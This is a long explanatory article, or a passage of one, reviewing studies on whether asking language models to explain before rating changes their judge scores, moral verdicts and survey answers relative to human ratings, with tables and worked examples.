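Suppose a teacher's marks have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's direct ratings have the same mean and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's marks, so the average squared difference is 1.0. When the model explains first, it lists more faults and its mean rating drops to 2.2. Its standard deviation stays at 1 and its correlation with the teacher's marks rises to 0.6, so the average squared difference is 0.64 + 0.80, or 1.44. Explaining has improved the ranking of the essays but moved the ratings further from the teacher's marks. A researcher with some of the teacher's marks could add 0.8 points to every rating and reduce the average squared difference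 to 0.80, but a student who receives the uncorrected rating is worse off than with a direct one.

Current judge models often rate text higher or lower overall than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared models with human raters on nine sets of text. On six of the seven sets that used ordered scales, all three language models they tested gave lower ratings on average than people did. On one of the seven, a set of essays by English learners, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human rating exactly 14% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30%. Individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unwritten conventions among the raters could produce such an offset, and reasoning longer about an essay would not obviously reveal those conventions to a model.

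### When the prompt already describes the scale

When the prompt spells out the rating conventions, asking for an explanation seems to help less. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o rate replies to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained a reference answer worth a 5 and criteria that described each score. They removed one or both of these, and tested the prompts with and without an explanation before the score. They took either a single score by greedy decoding or the average of five samples. The table shows the correlation with human ratings.

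| The prompt contains | Direct, one score | Explained, one score | Direct, mean of five | Explained, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Explaining made almost no difference when the model had the criteria. It helped when the criteria were missing, probably because the model then had to work out what a good reply would contain, but it helped much less than supplying the criteria did. The correlation of the averaged scores was 0.422 with neither criteria nor an explanation, 0.487 with only an explanation, and 0.641 with only the criteria.

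The gain from explaining also depended on whether the researchers used a single score or an average. With a reference answer but no criteria, explaining raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.064 for a single score but only 0.021 for an average. Averaging five direct scores gave about the same correlation (0.570) as taking one score after an explanation (0.571). Researchers who record one greedy score per item can therefore credit explaining with a gain that they could also have got by averaging a few direct scores.

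The criteria didn't need to be long, since describing only the scores of 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human ratings in a related test. But the comparison between direct and explained ratings used a single judge model, and most users won't be able to match its criteria, which were written by hand for that benchmark.

In a broader test, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) also found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning. The study used 20 datasets of human judgements, ranging from the grammar of sentences to the quality of recipes, and usually gave the models the same instructions as the human raters. Nine of the models were also tested with step-by-step reasoning, which improved agreement with the human judgements for some combinations of model and dataset but not for others.

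### Finding a mistake and deciding what it costs

Rating a piece of work involves finding its faults and merits, then converting them into points. Reasoning should help most with finding them, when the work contains steps that a reader can check, and a rubric should help most with converting them into points. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, provide some of the clearest evidence for this division. They tested three small Qwen 3 models with the reasoning mode off and on, using the same prompt. The models chose the better of two replies from RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues had also used, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with reasoning off and then on.

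| Model size (parameters) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

With reasoning on, all three models gained about 20 points on reasoning tasks, where a judge can work through a solution and look for an error. They gained only 0.1 to 3.5 points on safety, where the right choice depends on a policy about what a chatbot should refuse. With reasoning off, a written rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with the 87.7% it reached by reasoning. The rubric added only 1.5 points on reasoning tasks.

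Explaining doesn't always bring ratings closer to human ones, even when the work can be checked. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length before replying. The models rated SummEval's summaries with G-Eval's prompts, and they rated translations by listing errors and how serious each one was. The table shows agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau for summaries and Pearson correlation for English-to-German translations. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the model and humans put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Each cell gives the reasoning model's figure first.

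| Reasoning model and counterpart | Summaries, all qualities | Summaries, consistency | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.364 / 0.490 |
| R1 Llama 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.421 / 0.590 |
| R1 Qwen 32B and Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.388 / 0.521 |
| R1 Llama 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.251 / 0.312 | 0.310 / 0.476 |
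| o3-mini (high effort) and GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.577 / 0.410 |

In every pair, the reasoning model's ratings agreed with human ratings less on average than its counterpart's did. Reasoning models did worse in three of the five pairs even on consistency, where reasoning should help most because a judge can check each claim in the summary against the article. DeepSeek R1, however, did far better on consistency than V3.

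These pairs differ in more than reasoning. Developers trained the reasoning models further, mainly on problems with right answers, which could have changed how they rate prose. GPT-4o-mini is also only the presumed counterpart of o3-mini. Varying one model's reasoning effort avoids both problems, and the result fits the distinction between finding and converting. As o3-mini's effort increased from low to high, its agreement on English–German translations rose from 0.471 to 0.577, while its average agreement on summaries stayed between 0.333 and 0.337. Translation was the task whose prompt included an instruction to look for errors.

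### Grading mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study, found that whether explaining first helps a model grade mathematical proofs depends on how the model explains. Proofs should suit explaining first well, since a grader has to follow every step. The study tested five models on two sets of competition mathematics that people had graded. Letting the model reason freely often made its scores less consistent and had no significant effect on agreement with the human grades. Reasoning in a prescribed structure often improved agreement over giving a score with no reasoning, most of all for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

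A fixed structure probably helps because it makes every explanation examine the same parts of the proof. The most reliable method was a simpler, single prompt that told the model to compare the solution with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three strategies for all five models and came first for three. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and debate, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

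A follow-up, *Mixture of Graders*, tested 13 strategies and found that the best one for a given problem differed from the best overall strategy in 76% of cases. This is limited evidence that different problems need different strategies, because if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, the figure would be 12 in 13, or 92%. Better evidence comes from a small model that the researchers trained to choose a strategy based on the problem and its reference answer. It reduced the squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single strategy, so some problems do seem to need a different strategy.

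Even when a model finds the errors, it may misjudge how many marks to deduct for them. *RefGrader* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading proofs in one step, reliably flagged incorrect solutions but struggled to award partial credit. The paper proposes a multi-step grader that derives a rubric for each problem from reference solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found the same difficulty when it tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other strong models on mathematics written by people. The prompt told each judge to check the steps against the rubric, list the correct and incorrect reasoning and then add up a score. The researchers sorted disagreements of two points or more into four categories: the severity of errors, the norms for showing working, logical rigour and the recognition of insight. Most of these categories concern how much credit something deserves. The experiment can't show whether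 the reasoning helped, because it included no direct ratings for comparison.

Small flaws in a rubric can also mislead a judge model that reasons well. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, used three leading models to grade models' solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The team found that minor wording problems in the rubrics were a major source of disagreement between the judges' grades and its own. The judges were also too generous, so the team took the lowest of the three scores when they were within a point of each other. Scores for the learner essays were too harsh, so no single adjustment will correct judge models' scores in every case.

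### Model size, pairs and single scores

Differences in method may explain why Jayarao and colleagues found gains while Wang and colleagues' small models judged RewardBench less accurately after explaining. The loss occurred mainly when the models gave scores, and explaining mostly helped when they simply chose the better reply. Jayarao and colleagues tested only direct comparisons and recorded only the verdict, a setting where reasoning helps most and losing the spread of scores does no harm. Their models also reasoned at length, as they had been trained to, while Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short explanation.

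Weaker models may depend more on written reasoning in harder comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation from prompts and measured how consistent the judges' verdicts were. On easy comparisons, most models became less consistent, including many strong ones. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. A judge can be consistently wrong, so these results don't show that explanations brought the verdicts closer to people's.

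Bavaresco and colleagues' translation results do include human ratings, and they show the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's Spearman correlation with those ratings from 0.08 to 0.18 on English–German and from 0.02 to 0.13 on Chinese–English. The 70-billion-parameter version went from 0.14 to 0.16 and from 0.14 to 0.13. With reasoning, the small model agreed with the human raters about as well as the large one did, though neither agreed with them very well.

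A model can be too small to benefit from reasoning. Even with reasoning on, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing.

### Current judges and models that write nothing

By late 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had compared two of the decision models mentioned earlier, which write no text, with language models that reason. They tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider against Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev did significantly worse than a language model in four and significantly better in four. The Decider did worse in five and better in eight. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

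In checking whether chemistry students' answers contained the required points, Jev agreed with the teaching assistants' marks 81.0% of the time and the Decider 80.3%. The language models agreed less often, from 76.1% to 79.2% of the time, although the task seems to call for careful reasoning. Raising their reasoning effort didn't change the overall conclusions. On four of the six sets with more than one rater per item, none of the three language models matched the human ratings as often as one rater matched the others.

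Reasoning rarely led to a different mistake, although comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation. On the judgements that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of those "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. The others probably come from a shared misreading of the criteria, which can persist even when a model reasons at length.

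## Moral, value and survey ratings

Researchers can measure whether explaining first changes a model's answers to moral questions, makes them more consistent across repeated or reworded questions, or brings them closer to people's answers. They can't measure whether it makes the answers more accurate, because moral questions have no answer key. Matching people's answers doesn't show accuracy, since most people can be wrong. The match also depends on which people are used for comparison, and a model that moves closer to the average American opinion may move further from the average Iranian one.

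### Mean, spread and ranking

Asking a model to explain before it rates can change an item's mean rating, how much that rating varies between runs, or how the items rank. The table shows invented ratings of how wrong three acts are, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four runs for each act.

| Ratings | White lie | Broken promise | Keeping a lost wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 6, 6 |
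| Explained, means change | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 7, 7 |
| Explained, spread changes | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Explained, ranking changes | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 6, 6 |

In the second row, every mean rises by one point and nothing else changes. In the third, the means stay at 3, 4 and 5 but the runs no longer differ. In the last, the white lie and the broken promise trade places, which changes two means but leaves the average over all three acts at 4. A researcher who reports only that average will miss the change.

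Suppose people's average ratings are 3, 4 and 5. The ratings in the second row are all a point too high, yet their Spearman correlation with people's ratings is 1. In the last row, the overall average is right but the correlation is 0.5. The third row has the right overall average and a correlation of 1, although the model has lost all of its variation.

Variation between runs can also look like a change in ranking. If the researcher runs the direct prompt only once for each act, the white lie will get a higher rating than the broken promise a quarter of the time.

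Yes/no verdicts make the three kinds of change harder to tell apart. If a rating of 5 or more counts as "wrong", the broken promise gets that verdict in half of the direct runs and none of the runs in the third row, although the mean rating is 4 in both.

### Reasoning mode and moral verdicts

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with reasoning on. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing. In both modes, the model gave a yes/no verdict, then the ethical theory it said it was using, then a few sentences of reasons. Because the verdict came first, the visible reasons couldn't affect it, so the comparison tests only the reasoning that came before the reply.

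Madur ran each scenario three times in each mode and compared the majority answers.

| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdict changed | Stated theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Claude's reasoning was 33 tokens long, a sentence or two, while Qwen's was about 80 times as long. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini changed fewer than GPT-5.5 despite reasoning for six times as long. Five models are too few to show whether longer reasoning leads to more changed verdicts.

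Some of the changes are probably due to chance. For any model and mode, the verdict varied across the three runs on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model is evenly split on a scenario, three runs will give mixed verdicts 75% of the time, and the majority verdicts from two separate sets of three runs will differ 50% of the time. So chance should change at most about two thirds as many majority verdicts as there are scenarios with mixed runs, or about five. That could explain all of the changes in Claude and Gemini, but probably not all of those in DeepSeek and Qwen.

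The stated theory is even noisier than the verdict. It varied across runs on 4 to 22 scenarios, and the model chose it from six options, compared with two for the verdict. So although the theory changed more often than the verdict in all five models, this doesn't show that reasoning affects a model's justifications more than its conclusions.

Madur also found weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more on disputed cases. The five models disagreed on 21 scenarios when reasoning was off or minimal. With reasoning on, the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The 95% confidence interval for that rise is −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

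Even this may overstate the effect. The disputed scenarios are those where the first set of answers happened to differ, and some of those differences would probably have disappeared in a second set of runs without reasoning. The other 79 scenarios started with full agreement, so agreement could only fall, and it fell in four of them. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and those four lost 16, for a net gain of about 11 pairs in 1,000. A second set of runs with reasoning off would show how much of this gain is chance.

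The evidence on consistency is also limited. Ten of the cases each had three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, age or religion. With reasoning on, the number of these cases that received conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. But on ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each judged all ten pairs consistently without reasoning and only nine with it.

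Asking a model to reason may have little effect on the kind of moral argument it gives. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and asked them to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to respond as a moral philosopher. A judge model then sorted the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, compared with roughly 20% for people. The results did not differ significantly across the three prompts. However, the judge model needed reasons to sort the answers, so even the "direct" answers must have contained some, and the experiment doesn't compare answers with and without reasoning.

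### When ratings and choices move in opposite directions

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) used graded ratings, which can reveal smaller shifts than yes/no verdicts. Their scenarios described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models rated from 1 to 5 how responsible that patient was for the habit, the illness and not being chosen for the transplant. Seven of the models could run with reasoning on or off.

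| The patient's responsibility for | People's mean | All models, reasoning off | All models, reasoning on | Change in the same seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.41 | +0.11 |
| The illness | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.91 | +0.36 |
| Not being chosen | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.55 | +0.56 |

The last column is the fairest test because the two middle columns include different sets of models. On responsibility for the habit, the difference between the middle columns has the opposite sign from the last column. The rises on the other two questions were statistically significant, though barely so for the illness question. Averaged over the three questions, reasoning added more than 0.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but almost nothing for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

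Reasoning therefore brought the average ratings closer to people's. But in a second set of scenarios, where the models had to decide who got the kidney, it moved their choices further from people's. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. The seven models mostly chose to decide at random, in 81.5% of cases with reasoning off and 88.0% with it on. Two models account for most of that rise. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the patient without the habit 32.8% of the time with reasoning off and 1.7% with it on.

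The data can't settle whether this second change is a failure, because that depends on an ethical question. Giving both patients an equal chance is a respectable position in medical ethics, and Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing how the model's answers differ from people's, not endorsing either side.

The rest of the conversation affected the answers at least as much as reasoning did. In the main experiment, the models answered all the questions in one long conversation. Asking each question separately lowered the share of random choices across all the models from 83% to 64% and the rating for the habit by 0.39 points. Both changes are about three times as large as those from reasoning mode.

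The study also shows why matching the mean human rating makes a model only partly similar to people. The researchers ran each scenario ten times at a temperature of 1 and treated each run as a new participant. The typical model still gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of the runs, depending on the question. Ten runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for ten people, and the researchers based their statistical claims on differences between models.

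### Asking for the explanation before the verdict

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the visible explanation always came last. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the effect of putting it first. The study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that more information was needed. The explanation-first and verdict-first prompts both requested a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation, so the verdict-first prompt works like the rating-first control.

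Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 posts, ranging from 13% for Claude to 30% for Qwen. When the researchers repeated the original prompt, about 8.3% of verdicts changed. But that figure comes from the full set of 2,939 posts, and in most of those the models blamed the other party, which was their most stable verdict. The 100 posts included equal numbers of four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1, so a larger share were borderline cases. The rate of chance changes on these posts is probably higher than 8.3%, so the effect of the explanation is probably smaller than the difference between the two figures.

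In another comparison, the researchers kept the verdict first but moved the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model. This changed 22.5% of verdicts, almost exactly as many as asking for the explanation first. For GPT-4.1, it changed 39%, compared with 21% for the explanation. The number of changes alone therefore doesn't show that writing an explanation did anything more than an arbitrary change to the prompt would.

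When the verdict came first, 71.0% of verdicts blamed only one party. This fell to 67.2% when the explanation came first, and rose to 78.8% when the instructions moved to the system message. Explaining first may make a model more likely to consider both sides of a conflict, though the shift is under four points. A much larger share of individual verdicts changed, but many of these changes cancelled out or moved the blame from one party to the other.

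Models trained to reason were not much more stable. Across four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, 19.4% of verdicts changed. On posts where a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion under all three versions of the prompt, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on posts where it never did. Different models tended to check themselves on the same posts, so hard cases probably caused both the checking and the disagreement.

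Asking for a verdict can affect the judgement. When the models saw only the post, with no instructions, they mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model sorted these replies into the same categories, and 9.2% blamed only the narrator, compared with 38.2% under the usual prompt. If the first prompt in two-step elicitation doesn't mention the coming rating, the model may write a sympathetic reply instead of an assessment, and then base its rating on that reply.

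### Survey answers: one conversation or many

A model's survey answers can resemble people's in their averages, in how they vary, or in which answers go together. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured all three with 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For example, models rated how important family is in human life from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The models gave either a number alone or a step-by-step justification followed by a number. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire and counted as one respondent.

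The table shows, for each of four small models, the average squared difference between its mean answers in English and those of American respondents, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. On the same measure, the United States differs from the United Kingdom by 0.009 and from Iran by 0.046.

| Model | Greedy, number only | Greedy, explained | Sampled, number only | Sampled, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
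| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.125 |

For Mistral, explaining first doubled its difference from Americans with greedy decoding but nearly halved it with sampling. Qwen shows the same reversal. Whether explaining appears to make these models more or less like Americans therefore depends on the decoding method, probably because greedy decoding gives only one explanation for each answer, while the sampled average covers many.

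The reversal doesn't hold for every model or language. Explaining helped Llama in both settings, while EuroLLM showed the opposite pattern, with a large loss under sampling. In Czech, explaining made Qwen's answers less like Americans' even with sampling, increasing the difference from 0.041 to 0.048. Libovický recommends asking for explanations and sampling at least 100 conversations, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten samples. The EuroLLM results suggest testing this recommendation on each model first.

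The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution of answers instead of the averages, and lower values mean a closer match. With greedy decoding, having Qwen explain before rating more than doubled its difference from the American averages but slightly reduced its divergence, from 1.66 to 1.60.

### Matching averages with the wrong pattern

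A model can match people's distribution of answers on every question and still differ from them in how answers to different questions are related. Suppose four people rate two statements from 1 to 5, one about religion in public life and one about mothers staying at home. Their pairs of answers are (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4). Four runs of a model give (2, 2), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (4, 4). Each statement gets two 2s and two 4s from both groups, so the averages and distributions are identical. But the correlation between the two answers is 0 for the people and 1 for the model, as if everyone it simulated held one of two fixed sets of opinions.

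Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across conversations for the models, then measured the distance between the resulting tables. Tables for different countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The English-language models were 1.17 to 2.13 away from the American table, so each was further from it than any other country's table was.

Explaining before rating could make the correlations between a model's answers less like Americans' while bringing its averages closer to theirs. Mistral's averages came closest when it explained and the researcher sampled, but the distance between correlations rose from 1.17 to 1.62 because its answers became too predictable from one another. Qwen improved on both measures, and its distance fell from 2.13 to 1.25. After explaining, Llama's answers were about as strongly correlated overall as Americans'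 were, but the distance was still 1.29, so the correlations must have been between the wrong questions.

The experiment can't show that explanations caused the rigid patterns. Each conversation included all the earlier questions and answers, so the patterns could have come from a model staying consistent with what it had already written. Asking each question in a new conversation would remove that influence, but would leave no single respondent whose answers could be correlated. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

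### Predicting what people think

A survey can supply the right answer to a question about what people in a country believe. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models on moral questions of this kind from the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey. In one method, the model recalled a country's norms about a behaviour, reasoned about them and gave a score from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged five such scores. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to sentences calling the behaviour moral or immoral in that country.

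Scores given after reasoning had a higher Pearson correlation with the survey results for every model. The average gain was 0.098 on the World Values Survey and 0.168 on the Pew survey. Reasoning may not explain the whole gain, because the methods also differed in their instructions, the form of the answer and the use of repeated samples. More training in reasoning didn't guarantee a better result. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest correlation of the 20 models on the World Values Survey, 0.67.

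### When explaining lowered agreement with people

Asking for an explanation first clearly reduced agreement in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?*, which repeated three studies of how people judge robots. In the first, GPT-4 read about situations such as a robot knocking a box off a table, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should, for example, apologise, explain itself or ask for help. In the second, it rated how desirable, intentional and surprising a robot's or person's behaviour was. The third measured whether its ratings changed when a robot rather than a person did the same thing.

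The average Spearman correlation between the model's direct ratings and people's ratings was 0.82 in the first study and 0.83 in the second. Adding the step-by-step phrase lowered these by 0.15 and 0.12. In the third study, the direct correlation averaged 0.29, and the phrase lowered it by 0.24, to almost zero. The researchers suggest that these judgements rest on intuition and personal preference, so there is no chain of logic for the model to follow.

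The direct ratings are also a real example of a good ranking with a shifted mean. GPT-4 put the situations in much the same order as people did, but its ratings of a robot announcing what is happening or what it will do next averaged 1.8 points too high on the five-point scale. A robot that relied on these ratings might talk far too much. GPT-4 also rated robots' behaviour 1.3 points too desirable on a scale from −5 to 5.

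The drop in correlation is less conclusive than it looks. The first study had only 16 situations, so each correlation is imprecise, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The study also used greedy decoding, so each rating followed at most one explanation. With greedy decoding, explaining doubled Mistral's difference from American survey answers, but averaging over many conversations reversed that result. Nobody has repeated the robot ratings with an average over many explanations, so the drop may come from relying on a single explanation rather than from explaining itself.

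## How far a supplied explanation moves a rating

When a model writes its own explanation, that explanation may reflect the rating the model would have given without it. A researcher can isolate the explanation's effect by skipping the first step of two-step elicitation and supplying different explanations for the same item in the second prompt. Any difference in the ratings beyond chance then comes from the supplied text.

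### Arguments for and against the same answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, did this with 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQA, which asks how people feel and act in everyday situations. They kept the correct answer to each question and one wrong answer picked at random, which gave 200 question-answer pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the answer was plausible and one that it was implausible. Each argument was at most two sentences long, and the researchers told GPT-4o to argue the assigned side "no matter what".

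Raters then scored each answer as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). They saw no argument, the argument for, the argument against, or both. Eight OpenAI models and nine others each rated every pair in all four conditions, replying with only a point on the scale. Five people rated each pair in each condition, and the human ratings without an argument came from an earlier study. The table shows how the average rating changed compared with the no-argument condition.

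| Raters and questions | For, correct answer | For, wrong answer | Against, correct answer | Against, wrong answer | Both, correct answer | Both, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQA | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 | −0.60 | +0.16 |
| Other models, Social IQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
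| People, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 | −0.36 | +0.30 |

The largest changes were in the OpenAI models' ratings of correct answers after an opposing argument. On CommonsenseQA, the average fell from 4.30 to 2.56, or from "likely" to between "technically possible" and "plausible". The arguments added no facts about the situation and only mentioned circumstances that might hold, much as someone might argue that a dropped glass will bounce because it could land on a trampoline.

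The arguments also made the ratings less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without an argument, the OpenAI models rated correct CommonsenseQA answers 2.06 points higher than wrong ones. The gap shrank to 1.28 points with an argument for the answer and 1.08 with one against it, and it was still only 1.27 even with both.

Ratings may have moved partly because the prompt told raters to consider the argument. The experiment had no condition with irrelevant text or with an instruction to ignore the argument. Palta and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI models' ratings moved more because these models favour text by GPT-4o, a model from the same family, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

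### Defending an obvious answer

Arguments in favour of correct answers raised the models' ratings and lowered people's. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect a speaker to give no more information than necessary. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, a listener may conclude that it is merely plausible. In one question, a teacher explains a song at an upright piano, and the correct answer is that the students are in a music room. After people read that schools usually keep their pianos in music rooms, their average rating of that answer fell by a full point. The models' ratings also fell in this case, but by less.

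There is a duller explanation, which comes from the regression that Palta and colleagues used to find out why ratings changed. It predicts the change from the kind of argument and the initial rating, meaning the average rating without an argument:

$$\text{change} = b\,(\text{initial rating} - 3) + a$$

Here $a$ is the predicted change for an answer that starts at 3, and it depends on the kind of argument. For the OpenAI models and correct Social IQA answers, $b$ is −0.45, and $a$ is +0.71 for a supporting argument, −1.26 for an opposing one and −0.16 for both together. These answers started at 3.98 on average. The predicted change after an opposing argument is therefore −0.45 × 0.98 − 1.26, or −1.70, which matches the table.

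For people rating the same answers, $b$ is −0.46 and $a$ is +0.24 for a supporting argument, so an answer that started at 3 should rise slightly. But these answers started at 4.10, so the $b$ term subtracts 0.50 points and the predicted change is a fall of 0.26. People may have found the arguments mildly convincing while their high ratings moved towards the middle of the scale for another reason, such as chance or more cautious rating. Showing people a neutral text of the same length would help to decide between this and Grice's explanation.

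### The pull of the initial rating

Under the equation, opposing arguments lower a high initial rating more than a low one. With the OpenAI figures, an answer that starts at 5 should fall by 2.16 points and one that starts at 3 by 1.26. This doesn't support the description given by Palta and colleagues, who call the negative values of $b$ a strong anchoring effect and write that the higher the initial rating, the smaller the later change.

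Adding the initial rating to both sides makes $b$ easier to interpret:

$$\text{new rating} = 3 + (1+b)(\text{initial rating} - 3) + a$$

If $b$ were 0, differences between the initial ratings would carry over in full, and if it were −1 they would disappear. At −0.45, 55% of the difference remains. The initial rating does influence the later one, but a more negative $b$ means a weaker influence. Palta and colleagues found more negative values for wrong answers in five of six comparisons and concluded that anchoring was stronger there, but these values indicate weaker anchoring.

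This effect also differs from anchoring on an earlier score, because the prompt didn't include the models' initial ratings. Part of the effect is probably noise. If five people happen to rate an answer unusually high, the next five will tend to rate it lower whatever they read.

The paper describes the regression as causal, which is right for the arguments but not for the initial rating. The researchers controlled which argument each rater saw, and every pair appeared in every condition, so comparing averages is enough to show the arguments' effect. They didn't control the initial ratings, and answers that start high may differ in other ways, such as being easier to argue against. The length of an argument made almost no difference, though none was long.

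### Judges that see another model's reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) used much longer explanations. One model wrote out its reasoning and then answered a question. A judge model decided whether the answer was correct, based on either the answer alone or the answer and the reasoning. The judges gave a yes/no verdict without writing any reasoning of their own.

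The table covers 500 factual questions that people had typed into Google. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% were correct. The percentages follow from the error rates Tu and colleagues report.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
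| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
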